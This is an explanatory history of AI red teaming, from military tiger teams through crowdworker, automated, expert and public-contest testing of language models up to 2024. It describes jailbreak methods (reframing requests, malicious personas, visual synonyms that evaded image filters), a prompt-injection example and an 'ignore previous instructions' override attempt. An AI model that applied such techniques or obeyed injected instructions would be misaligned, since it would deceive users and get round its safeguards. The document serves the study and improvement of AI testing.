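# The professionalization of AI red teaming and who gets to do it

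## What AI red teaming is and where the practice came from

AI red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that the people responsible for it can fix the failure, or at least weigh it, before release. A tester might spend an hour trying to talk a chatbot into insulting its user, or several weeks trying to steal the model it runs on. Some testers work for the developer. Others are biologists or lawyers invited by the developer, freelancers paid per task, hackers competing for a prize, or members of the public. AI models now also write many of the attacks.

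Governments have relied on AI red teaming without saying much about what it involves. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) counted eight mentions of it in US President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The order defined it as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, mostly by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague. It left open which flaws testers should look for, who besides the developer should take part, what resources they need, and what anyone should do with the findings.

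### Security and safety

The term is vague partly because it covers two jobs. One is security testing, which checks whether an attacker can subvert the system. The other is safety testing, which checks whether the system can cause harm, even without an attacker. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm, with security protecting a system from its surroundings and safety protecting the surroundings from the system.

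A thief who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) exploits a security flaw, while a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine to a patient who asks in good faith has a safety flaw. Some cases are both, because someone who subverts a system can use it to hurt others, so Khlaaf allows that a security threat can be one kind of safety hazard.

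The two jobs call for different people. A nurse may be the right person to catch the wrong dose but no use against the thief. On the security side, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for red teams that can imitate the most capable state attackers, who might steal model weights or sabotage a laboratory's critical computing work. No common standard for testing at that level exists yet. The agenda also warns that organisations often give their red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, and give them no power to make anyone fix the problems they find.

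### From war games to tiger teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when red stood for the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions a much older precedent, the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, whose job from the thirteenth century was to argue against candidates for sainthood. In each case, an institution allows some of its own people to act as its opponents.

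Computer security took up the idea once many users began to share one machine. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, credits the US Department of Defense with driving the development of sophisticated methods for breaking into computers. The specialists who broke in were known as tiger teams. Majumdar and colleagues place that phrase loosely in the 1990s, but Karger and Schell (1974) already use it in *Multics Security Evaluation*.

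Karger and Schell were US Air Force officers whose work shows what such a team was for. An Air Force data centre wanted a single computer to serve Pentagon users at every level of clearance, from unclassified to top secret. It was considering Multics, a Honeywell system, and the evaluators attacked copies of it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an Air Force research centre. They found weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They concluded that Multics was better designed than its contemporaries but safe only where every user already held a clearance.

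The officers also wrote that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". They found that managers of computers that such teams had broken into were very reluctant to release the details. They thought this secrecy did nothing to deter a skilled attacker and delayed a proper solution.

Attacking systems with permission later became a profession. The National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s, and companies now routinely hire penetration testers to break into their systems under agreed rules. A full red team exercise goes further than searching for vulnerabilities. Khlaaf describes it as a realistic test of whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack.

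*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, proposed extending red teaming to AI systems. Microsoft founded a team to do this the same year. The report's open questions included what skills it takes to undermine an AI system, who has them, and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build one.

### What changed on the way to AI

The most obvious change is the means of attack. Breaking into Multics took a thorough knowledge of its processor, but people who cannot program can attack a chatbot with a paragraph of English or any other language the model handles.

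Chance also plays a larger part. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an attack that fails once may work a minute later with the same wording. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure, and a single success doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into the same problem.

AI models are also harder to repair than conventional software, which programmers can often fix with a small change to the code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that slightly altered pictures can fool image-recognition systems, and they have made little progress in preventing this. It is also hard to find out why a model failed, because nobody can tell from the source code. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI and computer-security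 red teams to work together, rightly add that ordinary computing has permanent flaws too, such as the Spectre family of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers manage those by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence that make new ones harder. They manage AI's weaknesses in much the same way, but in AI, flaws that can't be fixed are the usual case.

After these changes, it was unclear whether the old name still fitted. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the large AI developers, issued *What is Red Teaming?*, which acknowledged that the term lacked clarity. It defined red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The Forum said that testing often covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as what a model writes. But its four examples,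 from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, consist mostly of people or other models putting questions to a model and judging the answers.

After a large public contest in August 2023, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objected that "red teaming" had come to mean little more than prompting. That meaning leaves out model theft, the poisoning of training data, and every AI system that does not take instructions in ordinary language. Some months earlier, Khlaaf had complained that the testers of language models were actually doing stress testing, an established technique for finding how a system behaves at its limits. They looked for harmful outputs but did not measure how ready the model was to withstand an attacker.

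The definition matters because a regulator who requires "red teaming" without defining it may get any of these activities. Usage still hasn't settled. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outsourcing firms described their work as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while another participant compared red teams to security guards who keep harmful information away from the system.

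### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and success rates

Three terms recur in accounts of this work. An imaginary cooking assistant, trained by its developer to discuss only food, can illustrate them.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an assistant may refuse to write a poem about football, but write it when the user asks for the same poem as lettering for a birthday cake.

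*Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that the system reads. Suppose a user asks an AI to summarize a recipe on a website. The site's owner has added a line telling any AI that reads the page to recommend the owner's cookbook. The summary ends by recommending it, and the user is the victim of the attack.

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a human or machine judge counts as producing the harmful behaviour the tester wanted. If the cake request yields a football poem in 12 of 100 attempts, the rate is 12 per cent.

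The figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how many tries the testers get. Suppose they may try each request ten times and need only one success. If one try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The cake trick now scores 72 per cent, although the assistant is no easier to fool. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons that go wrong in this way. In one, an attack with a reported success rate of 89 per cent had 392 tries per prompt, while the attack it beat, at 31 per cent, had one. With 392 tries, a prompt that works once in a hundred tries has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same researchers sent 160 plain prompts, with no trickery, to Llama 2, a 2023 model. With fifty tries each,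 and the model set to answer more randomly, the success rate was 83 per cent. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent with one try each, although the two studies used different judges.

The judge can also distort the results. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure, which would be perfectly precise but have nothing to do with safety. More realistically, a judge may make different mistakes on different systems. In the paper's worked example, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50 per cent, and the judge is right about each 80 per cent of the time, yet one scores 60 and the other 46.

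### Why the choice of tester might matter

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The Air Force officers gave this warning, and CSET (2025) repeated it half a century later. It applies fully to general-purpose models because nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that who is on the team and what instructions they receive can change which risks an exercise covers.

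AI red teamers have no complete list of failures that any careful person could work through. Someone has to imagine an attack that exposes a failure, someone has to recognise that the result is harmful, and the organisation has to prioritise the report enough to act on it. A tester's background could make a difference at each step.

Suppose the cooking assistant puts soy sauce, which usually contains wheat, into recipes for people who cannot eat gluten. A tester who avoids gluten because of coeliac disease is more likely than most to ask for a gluten-free stir-fry. Another tester might ask for one too, but overlook the soy sauce and pass the recipe. Even after someone reports the problem, a manager still has to decide whether it takes priority over the football poems.

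Google DeepMind acknowledges in its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum document that the results of manual testing vary with the tester's creativity, and that testers can miss critical problems. Convenience also affects the results. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues noted that some testers on a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

Instructions also affect what red teaming finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, some of which called for no particular expertise and others for licensed professionals. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the attacker's instructions. Very broad or very specific descriptions of the risk produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Because the attackers were AI models,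 the experiment did not measure how much human expertise matters. But anyone who attributes a difference in findings to the testers' backgrounds should first check that they all had the same instructions.

Recognising harm can require technical knowledge. Anthropic's contribution to the same document observes that one alarming answer about biology is not enough to cause real-world harm, since the model would have to be precise and reliable across many tasks. A layperson would struggle to judge that. Recognising harm can also depend on how it is defined. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity, and found that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) likewise concludes that social values and disciplinary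 priorities shape work that is often seen as purely technical.

Gillespie and colleagues offer a precedent from social media, where platforms that began by having their own employees look for harmful content often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. The analogy gives reason to suspect the same blind spot in AI testing, but the essay reports no new study of red teams to show whether it exists.

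Setting priorities depends more on whether testers work inside or outside the company than on what they know. CSET points out that a developer's predictions about its model's effects inform the choice of testers and scenarios, and what the developer does with the results. When Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot, more than 50 specialists from across the company worked in weekly rounds alongside the people who measured and repaired problems, and new findings changed the order of work. Insiders have that kind of access, but Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, or to raise a concern in public without breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

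## Paid crowds and invited experts, 2021 to 2023

The first large groups of people to red team language models were crowdworkers, who take small paid jobs through online labour platforms. Researchers already relied on them to label data. Chatbot developers worried most about their chatbots using offensive language, and spotting it seemed to need no training.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, part of what is now Meta, asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into saying something unsafe. Workers in an earlier project had written insults designed to get past an automatic filter, but these workers attacked the chatbot itself, in 14-turn conversations. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed what share of the population would object to it. Three other workers then checked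 the labels.

The exercise produced 5,784 conversations. The workers were often blunt, and in more than 42 per cent of the conversations they sent at least three messages that were offensive or asked an inappropriate question. This worked fairly well, as the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9 per cent of harmless ones.

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a better filter. On a test set from the same exercise, human raters accepted 55 per cent of the unprotected chatbot's replies, and 96.6 per cent once the researchers had added the new filter and another that steered the bot away from sensitive topics. The researchers asked whether a failure rate of 3.4 per cent under attack was low enough to release a chatbot, but did not answer the question.

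The researchers also acknowledged that all the workers whose labels the filter learned from were English speakers in the United States. They warned that the method might miss offence to minority groups, because several people had to agree on the label for each test example. They also cautioned against ranking the bots by how often each had failed during the exercise, since the workers' experience and skill had varied over its course.

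Google used a similar task for its chatbot LaMDA. The instructions in *LaMDA* (2022) gave testers five to ten exchanges to provoke an unsafe reply and referred them to a written description of what counted as unsafe.

### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic ran a much larger exercise between November 2021 and June 2022 and described it in unusual detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022). The company collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers in the United States, recruiting 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

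The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so their pay met or exceeded California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. Upwork freelancers received $20 an hour. The researchers estimated that the crowd alone cost at least $60,000, or roughly $1.50 an attack, and that the full cost, including engineers and computing, was at least ten times as much.

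The researchers instructed workers to "make the AI behave badly" and left most other decisions to them. They gave workers a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Before starting, each worker wrote a sentence or so about their plan. The researchers also warned workers about upsetting material and told them to choose only topics they could tolerate.

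At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to get a harmful reply, which raises the success rate. The choices also provided training data on which replies people considered worse. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (a failure) to 4 (a great success).

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately did not define "harmful", which they considered too complex and subjective, and let the workers decide. Google's testers had a definition to consult. This choice can affect the results. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, AI attackers succeeded less often when their instructions explicitly defined harm and more often when the instructions included examples.

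#### Who the workers were

Only 115 of the 324 workers completed a demographic survey. They were 60 women, 54 men and one non-binary person. Ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25. According to the paper's text, 79 per cent were white, compared with 75.8 per cent of the US population, and 66 per cent had a degree, compared with 32.9 per cent. The shares in the paper's table are slightly different.

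Almost two thirds of the workers are missing from these figures, and because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not connect anyone's background with the attacks that person wrote. The largest public record of human red teaming at the time therefore could not show whether, say, older workers found different failures from younger ones.

About 50 of the 324 participants produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Nobody can tell how many of those 50 answered the survey.

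Some workers were also much better at the job than others. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each person's skill statistically and found that allowing for it did not change their main conclusions about the models. This supports the comparison between models but doesn't improve coverage, because a statistical correction cannot add the attacks that other people would have thought of.

Paying workers by the set encouraged them to work fast. Some wrote a template that asked for insults and then changed only the target and the first letter, which let them produce many attacks with little thought. People who had worked on user safety at large technology companies advised the researchers to pay for time instead. The researchers did so later, when Upwork freelancers reviewed a sample of the attacks.

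#### How often the reviewers disagreed

The review covered 1,000 attacks, and three reviewers judged the success of each. Together with the original worker, this gave four ratings per attack. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The four raters reached 0.32 on the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and to 0.55 when they left out the original worker. They described the agreement as poor to fair.

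Workers rated about 35 per cent of their own attacks as successful. If two raters each gave that verdict at random at the same rate, they would agree 54.5 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.49 then corresponds to agreement on about 77 per cent of attacks, so any two raters would disagree on nearly one in four. Offensiveness was harder to judge than the researchers had assumed when they chose untrained workers.

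The reviewers also sorted the attacks by topic. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying. Attempts to elicit non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, and Ganguli and colleagues suggested that such attacks may be subtler. Reviewers also often used the label "Other", a sign that the list of 20 topics was incomplete.

#### What the crowd found and missed

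Each worker attacked a randomly chosen model without knowing which one it was. There were three sizes and four levels of protection:

- a plain language model, shown one example of a conversation;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that wrote 16 replies to each message, from which a scoring program passed on the two it judged least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that the scoring program would rate well.

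The 14 examples made no clear difference against live attackers, although they had looked effective in earlier tests with fixed questions. Models that picked from 16 replies resisted best, but often by dodging the question. The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, according to the automatic harmfulness score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. All of these models date from 2022 and were far less capable than current systems.

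The gaps in the data bear more directly on who should do the testing. The models had been trained on a lot of code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. Some workers asked about bombs or illegal drugs, but the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one, so a confident but wrong answer about chemistry could have counted as a successful attack.

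A handful of Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that 324 paid outsiders had missed and that appeared nowhere in the released data. They asked the model to play a malicious character. The comparison is suggestive, but the staff differed from the crowd in several ways, any of which might explain the result. They knew how the models worked, did not have to finish sets for pay, and could follow a promising idea for as long as they liked.

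Ganguli and colleagues proposed asking specialist organisations to test the models and letting workers flag attacks that needed an expert to judge. They also suggested combining free exploration with a list of known harms, so that someone would try each one. However, too many instructions might stifle creativity, and they did not know how much instruction to give. They wanted the field to settle some questions together, including "Who should red team and why?" They had answered that question, and the question of whether to publish the attacks, largely on their own.

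### A model that writes the attacks

While Anthropic was still collecting attacks from people, researchers at DeepMind tried to find failures without a crowd. They were responding to the failure of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages. Microsoft admitted to a "critical oversight" in its preparations. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that handwritten tests would always leave such gaps, because human effort is expensive and limits how many failures anyone can look for. Ethan Perez, the first author, also worked on the Anthropic study.

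In their method, one language model wrote a question, the chatbot under test answered it, and a third program, the classifier, judged whether the answer was offensive. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the first model only the start of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions whose answers the classifier found offensive. An attacker trained this way tends to repeat one successful approach, so they added a penalty for straying too far from its original writing. When they relaxed the penalty, more than 40 per cent of questions succeeded, but 78 per cent of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it reliably produced a bad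 answer. This version had the highest success rate but was poor at finding different kinds of failure.

Perez and colleagues compared their automated methods with 2,598 opening questions that Facebook's crowdworkers had written. One version of the trained attacker matched the human questions for both variety and success. The human questions were more often offensive themselves, at 36 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent from the simplest automated method and at most 19 per cent from the trained ones. The researchers also listed the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies and found that 37 never appeared in the Facebook conversations. They concluded that automated testing complements human testing.

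The 37 phrases are weaker evidence of human blind spots than they look, because the automated attacker made half a million attempts and the crowd had attacked different, smaller chatbots that may have failed in different ways.

The automated test still depended on people. Its classifier had learned what counts as offensive from the Facebook data, so the test reflected the judgement of American crowdworkers and could miss any offence they had overlooked. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that bias in either the attacker or the classifier could hide failures, and did not claim that the method would find every failure.

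Testing at this volume did reveal problems that a small crowd could easily miss. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the researchers used the attacker to generate requests for phone numbers, some replies contained real ones, including a suicide hotline offered in the wrong context. Someone checking a few hundred conversations might never see such a reply, or might assume the number was made up.

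Automated red teaming has since come to dominate the research literature. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 190 were automated and 38 relied on people.

### Inviting the experts

Most crowdworkers could not tell whether instructions for a laboratory experiment would work, and a classifier trained on insults could not detect this either. As models grew more capable, developers began to recruit people with expertise in relevant subjects.

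OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in February 2022, before its release, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). With the earlier text model GPT-3, by contrast, OpenAI had let vetted companies build products while scholars were still examining the model for bias.

The outside researchers led OpenAI to change both the system and its release. They found that prompts known as visual synonyms got past the safeguards against sexually explicit images. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), an account by the company's staff, reports that OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before deployment. The researchers also advised OpenAI to open the system only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI agreed. Vox found about 400 people using it at that stage,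 including employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists. The restriction did not last long. By 18 May, OpenAI had announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would add up to 1,000 new users a week.

Bias is a less flattering case. OpenAI published examples showing that DALL-E 2 reproduced stereotypes of lawyers and flight attendants, and released the preview anyway. It later changed the system to show more varied people when a prompt did not specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI had known about the problem before the release but had no good remedy ready. For example, when its researchers filtered sexual images out of the training data, the system drew fewer women.

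OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's priorities for this model included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model could act on its own or seek power. The experts' work led OpenAI to collect extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals.

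According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, the company found these people by approaching researchers and professionals with a track record in risks it had already identified. Most had advanced education or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that this probably affected how they interpreted risks and what they tried. Recruiting experts in known risks is likely to help a developer understand those risks better, but it leaves no expert assigned to risks that nobody on the staff has thought of.

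In July 2023, Anthropic published *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, which described more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity specialists. The specialists tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone obtain or design a biological weapon. They found that the models could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic reported that changes to training reduced the harmful answers.

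To test Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta used over 350 people drawn from its employees, contract workers and outside vendors, according to its paper on the model. Some were specialists in subjects such as election fraud, civil rights and cybersecurity, and Meta also sought a range of ethnic and economic backgrounds. Meta measured progress by the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a reply breaking its rules. For the smallest version of the model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

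That measure accounts for human effort, which a plain attack success rate does not. But it can fall either because the model has improved or because the testers are tired or short of ideas, and a new group of testers might push it up again. It also counts every violation equally, so an expert who spends a day finding one serious flaw scores worse than someone who finds a new way each hour to make the model swear.

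#### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

In September 2023 OpenAI replaced its one-off invitations with a standing list. Its open call for a Red Teaming Network named 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, anthropology and finance (OpenAI, 2023). Applicants had to have expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but they did not need technical ability or any experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people who spoke more than one language or came from under-represented groups or regions.

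Membership might take only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI would choose which members to ask for each project and pay them for their time, though the call gave no rate. Members had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and some work might stay confidential indefinitely. The company said it had published many of its findings in the past.

The open call addressed part of the weakness OpenAI had admitted in its GPT-4 testing, because people outside the company's circle could now apply. OpenAI still decided who joined, which models they saw and when. An expert in a field the company had not considered could apply, but might wait a long time to be asked to test anything.

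### Official recognition

By then the US government had adopted red teaming as a policy. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders red team new models for misuse, risks to society and national security threats, including biological and cyber ones. They also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, with the results of safety tests. In August several developers opened their models to a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention, and in September eight more companies signed up to the commitments.

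The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. They set no minimum number of testers or hours and required no particular qualifications.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to add a legal duty to report. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies building the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

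The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, to write guidelines for red teaming, which could have filled the gaps in the order's definition. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) credits executive action with spreading awareness of the practice.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The companies' July 2023 promises were not part of the order, but they had always been voluntary.

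## Public events and prize contests, 2023 to 2026

Developers had hired crowdworkers and invited experts to test language models. From 2023, other organisers began to admit people whom no developer had chosen. Some held public events where a large, deliberately mixed crowd took short turns testing the models. Others ran prize contests that anyone could enter but that paid only for success, and a small number of contestants kept working for weeks.

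### DEF CON 31

In August 2023 the DEF CON convention in Las Vegas hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, published on the White House website, Mislove (2023) described it as the first public event of its kind. The organisers were AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, an AI-testing nonprofit led by the researcher Rumman Chowdhury. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

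The organisers wanted people who would not normally go to a hacker convention. According to their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, SeedAI worked with a network of community colleges to find students to sponsor, and 220 came from 18 states. Black Tech Street, a community group, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, argued that a small group who knew nothing of other people's lives could not ensure that AI helped those people. About 2,500 people queued on the first day, and 2,244 took part over two and a half days.

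Each person had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of the 21 challenges as possible, which appeared in random order. The organisers based the challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document with five principles. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number. Others were to make a model do a sum wrong, invent a mountain range, claim to be human, make excuses for forced child labour, or do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English.

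Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded. Independent judges reviewed the accepted ones and gave them points, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. The winner, Cody Ho, was a Stanford computer science student specialising in AI.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances. These totals work out to an acceptance rate of 42 per cent and nearly eight conversations per person, but the slides report 45.39 per cent and 3.82.

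Participants had 50 minutes for 21 challenges, so they had to choose. The credit card puzzle drew 2,350 conversations, more than any other challenge. The multilingual challenge drew 414, and only 191 went to "overcorrection", where participants had to show a model treating a minority group and a majority group inconsistently. The organisers had gone to great trouble to assemble a mixed crowd, which probably had most to offer on those last two challenges, but the time limit favoured quick puzzles.

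### Easy failures and hard ones

The organisers published their full report in April 2024. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives the success rates. Judges accepted 76 per cent of submitted attempts to elicit faulty maths, 61 per cent of those for invented geography and 45 per cent of those for false claims about the law. More than half of the submitted attempts to get the credit card number, or administrator rights on a fictional company's network, succeeded. Contestants found it much harder to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another (24 per cent) or excuse human rights abuses (20 per cent).

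These are shares of what people chose to submit. They leave out attempts that people abandoned, so they can't show how often a model fails. Journalists drew opposite conclusions from them. CyberScoop saw wide gaps in the models' safety systems, while ITPro Today concluded that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into factual errors.

Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, the best-known trick at the time, failed in all 580 attempts. Familiar personas such as the evil twin mostly failed too, although the report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and story-writing among the successful strategies. Questions with a false assumption worked best. One contestant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest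 iron producer. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described its large reserves of high-quality ore.

Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs. This is the best argument for public testing to come out of the event. People often put false assumptions into questions without meaning to attack anything, and a professional attacker might not count that as an attack. But a convention was hardly necessary to find these problems, since a developer can measure bad arithmetic with a list of sums, and any few hundred ordinary users would probably have run into the problem with false premises.

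### What became of the results

The organisers had promised a report in February 2024 and the full data by August. The report came out about two months late, and the data appeared on Humane Intelligence's GitHub page. The report expresses the hope that developers will use the conversations as a benchmark.

The released outputs carried no vendor names, which made it hard to hold any developer to account. Readers could not tell whose model had invented a law or revealed the credit card number, or check whether the company had fixed the problem. Ranking the vendors would have been unfair anyway, because some supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete products with extra filtering. Google and Cohere, whose models were tested, had employees among the report's authors, and every partner received a copy to review before publication. The report described its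 analysis as independent.

Some criticism came from people close to the event, including Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who worked on an AI vulnerability database that was one of its community partners. Even in the closing session, people discussed whether the exercise should be called red teaming at all. A week after the convention, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) warned in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* that the hype could crowd out debate about whether the method worked, and said it was too early to know whether the data would be useful. But they credited the event with letting amateurs try an activity that the White House and the companies had put at the centre of AI safety. CSET, which had complained that the event reduced red teaming to prompting, also thought it was a good way to educate the public, and hoped that future versions would let the hackers in the audience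 use their hacking skills.

### A slower event in 2024

AI Village returned to DEF CON in August 2024 with a format that CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called less flashy and more procedural. Over two days, the 495 participants all tested one system, built on the OLMo model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They had to write a "flaw report" arguing, with evidence, that the system departed from its documentation, and a trick that worked once was not supposed to be enough.

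*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective and compares the handling of each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because a report showed one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic flaw. During the first day, they added $50 awards for interesting single prompts to the $500 awards for systematic failures, but they stopped paying the smaller awards by the end of the day because participants could produce single jailbreaks in bulk. In total, they paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

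One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks, and was annoyed when the judges rejected them and when the $50 awards for jailbreaks ended. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate general failures. He won $2,350, almost a third of all the money awarded. Like most participants, he concentrated on getting past the system's content filter. Another successful participant, who came from policy research, tested the model on a particular use that its broad documentation implied it could serve. Their backgrounds seem to have steered them towards different targets, though two people are little evidence.

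The judges also discovered that they had connected the filter more permissively than they intended, which made jailbreaks easier, and that participants could not see that setting. So some of the reports were more about how the organisers had assembled the system than about OLMo.

This format was an improvement on 50-minute sessions with a leaderboard, but it took a lot of labour. Researchers in AI safety, security and law spent two days giving individual feedback in person, for fewer than a quarter as many participants as the year before. McGregor and colleagues doubted that the format would work online without a reputation system to filter out people who submitted weak reports.

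### NIST and the CAMLIS exercise

In autumn 2024 Humane Intelligence tried combining open enrolment with a selected team. The open part belonged to Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a pilot run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did, according to the organisers' own account, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Participants worked online, trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide give away plots.

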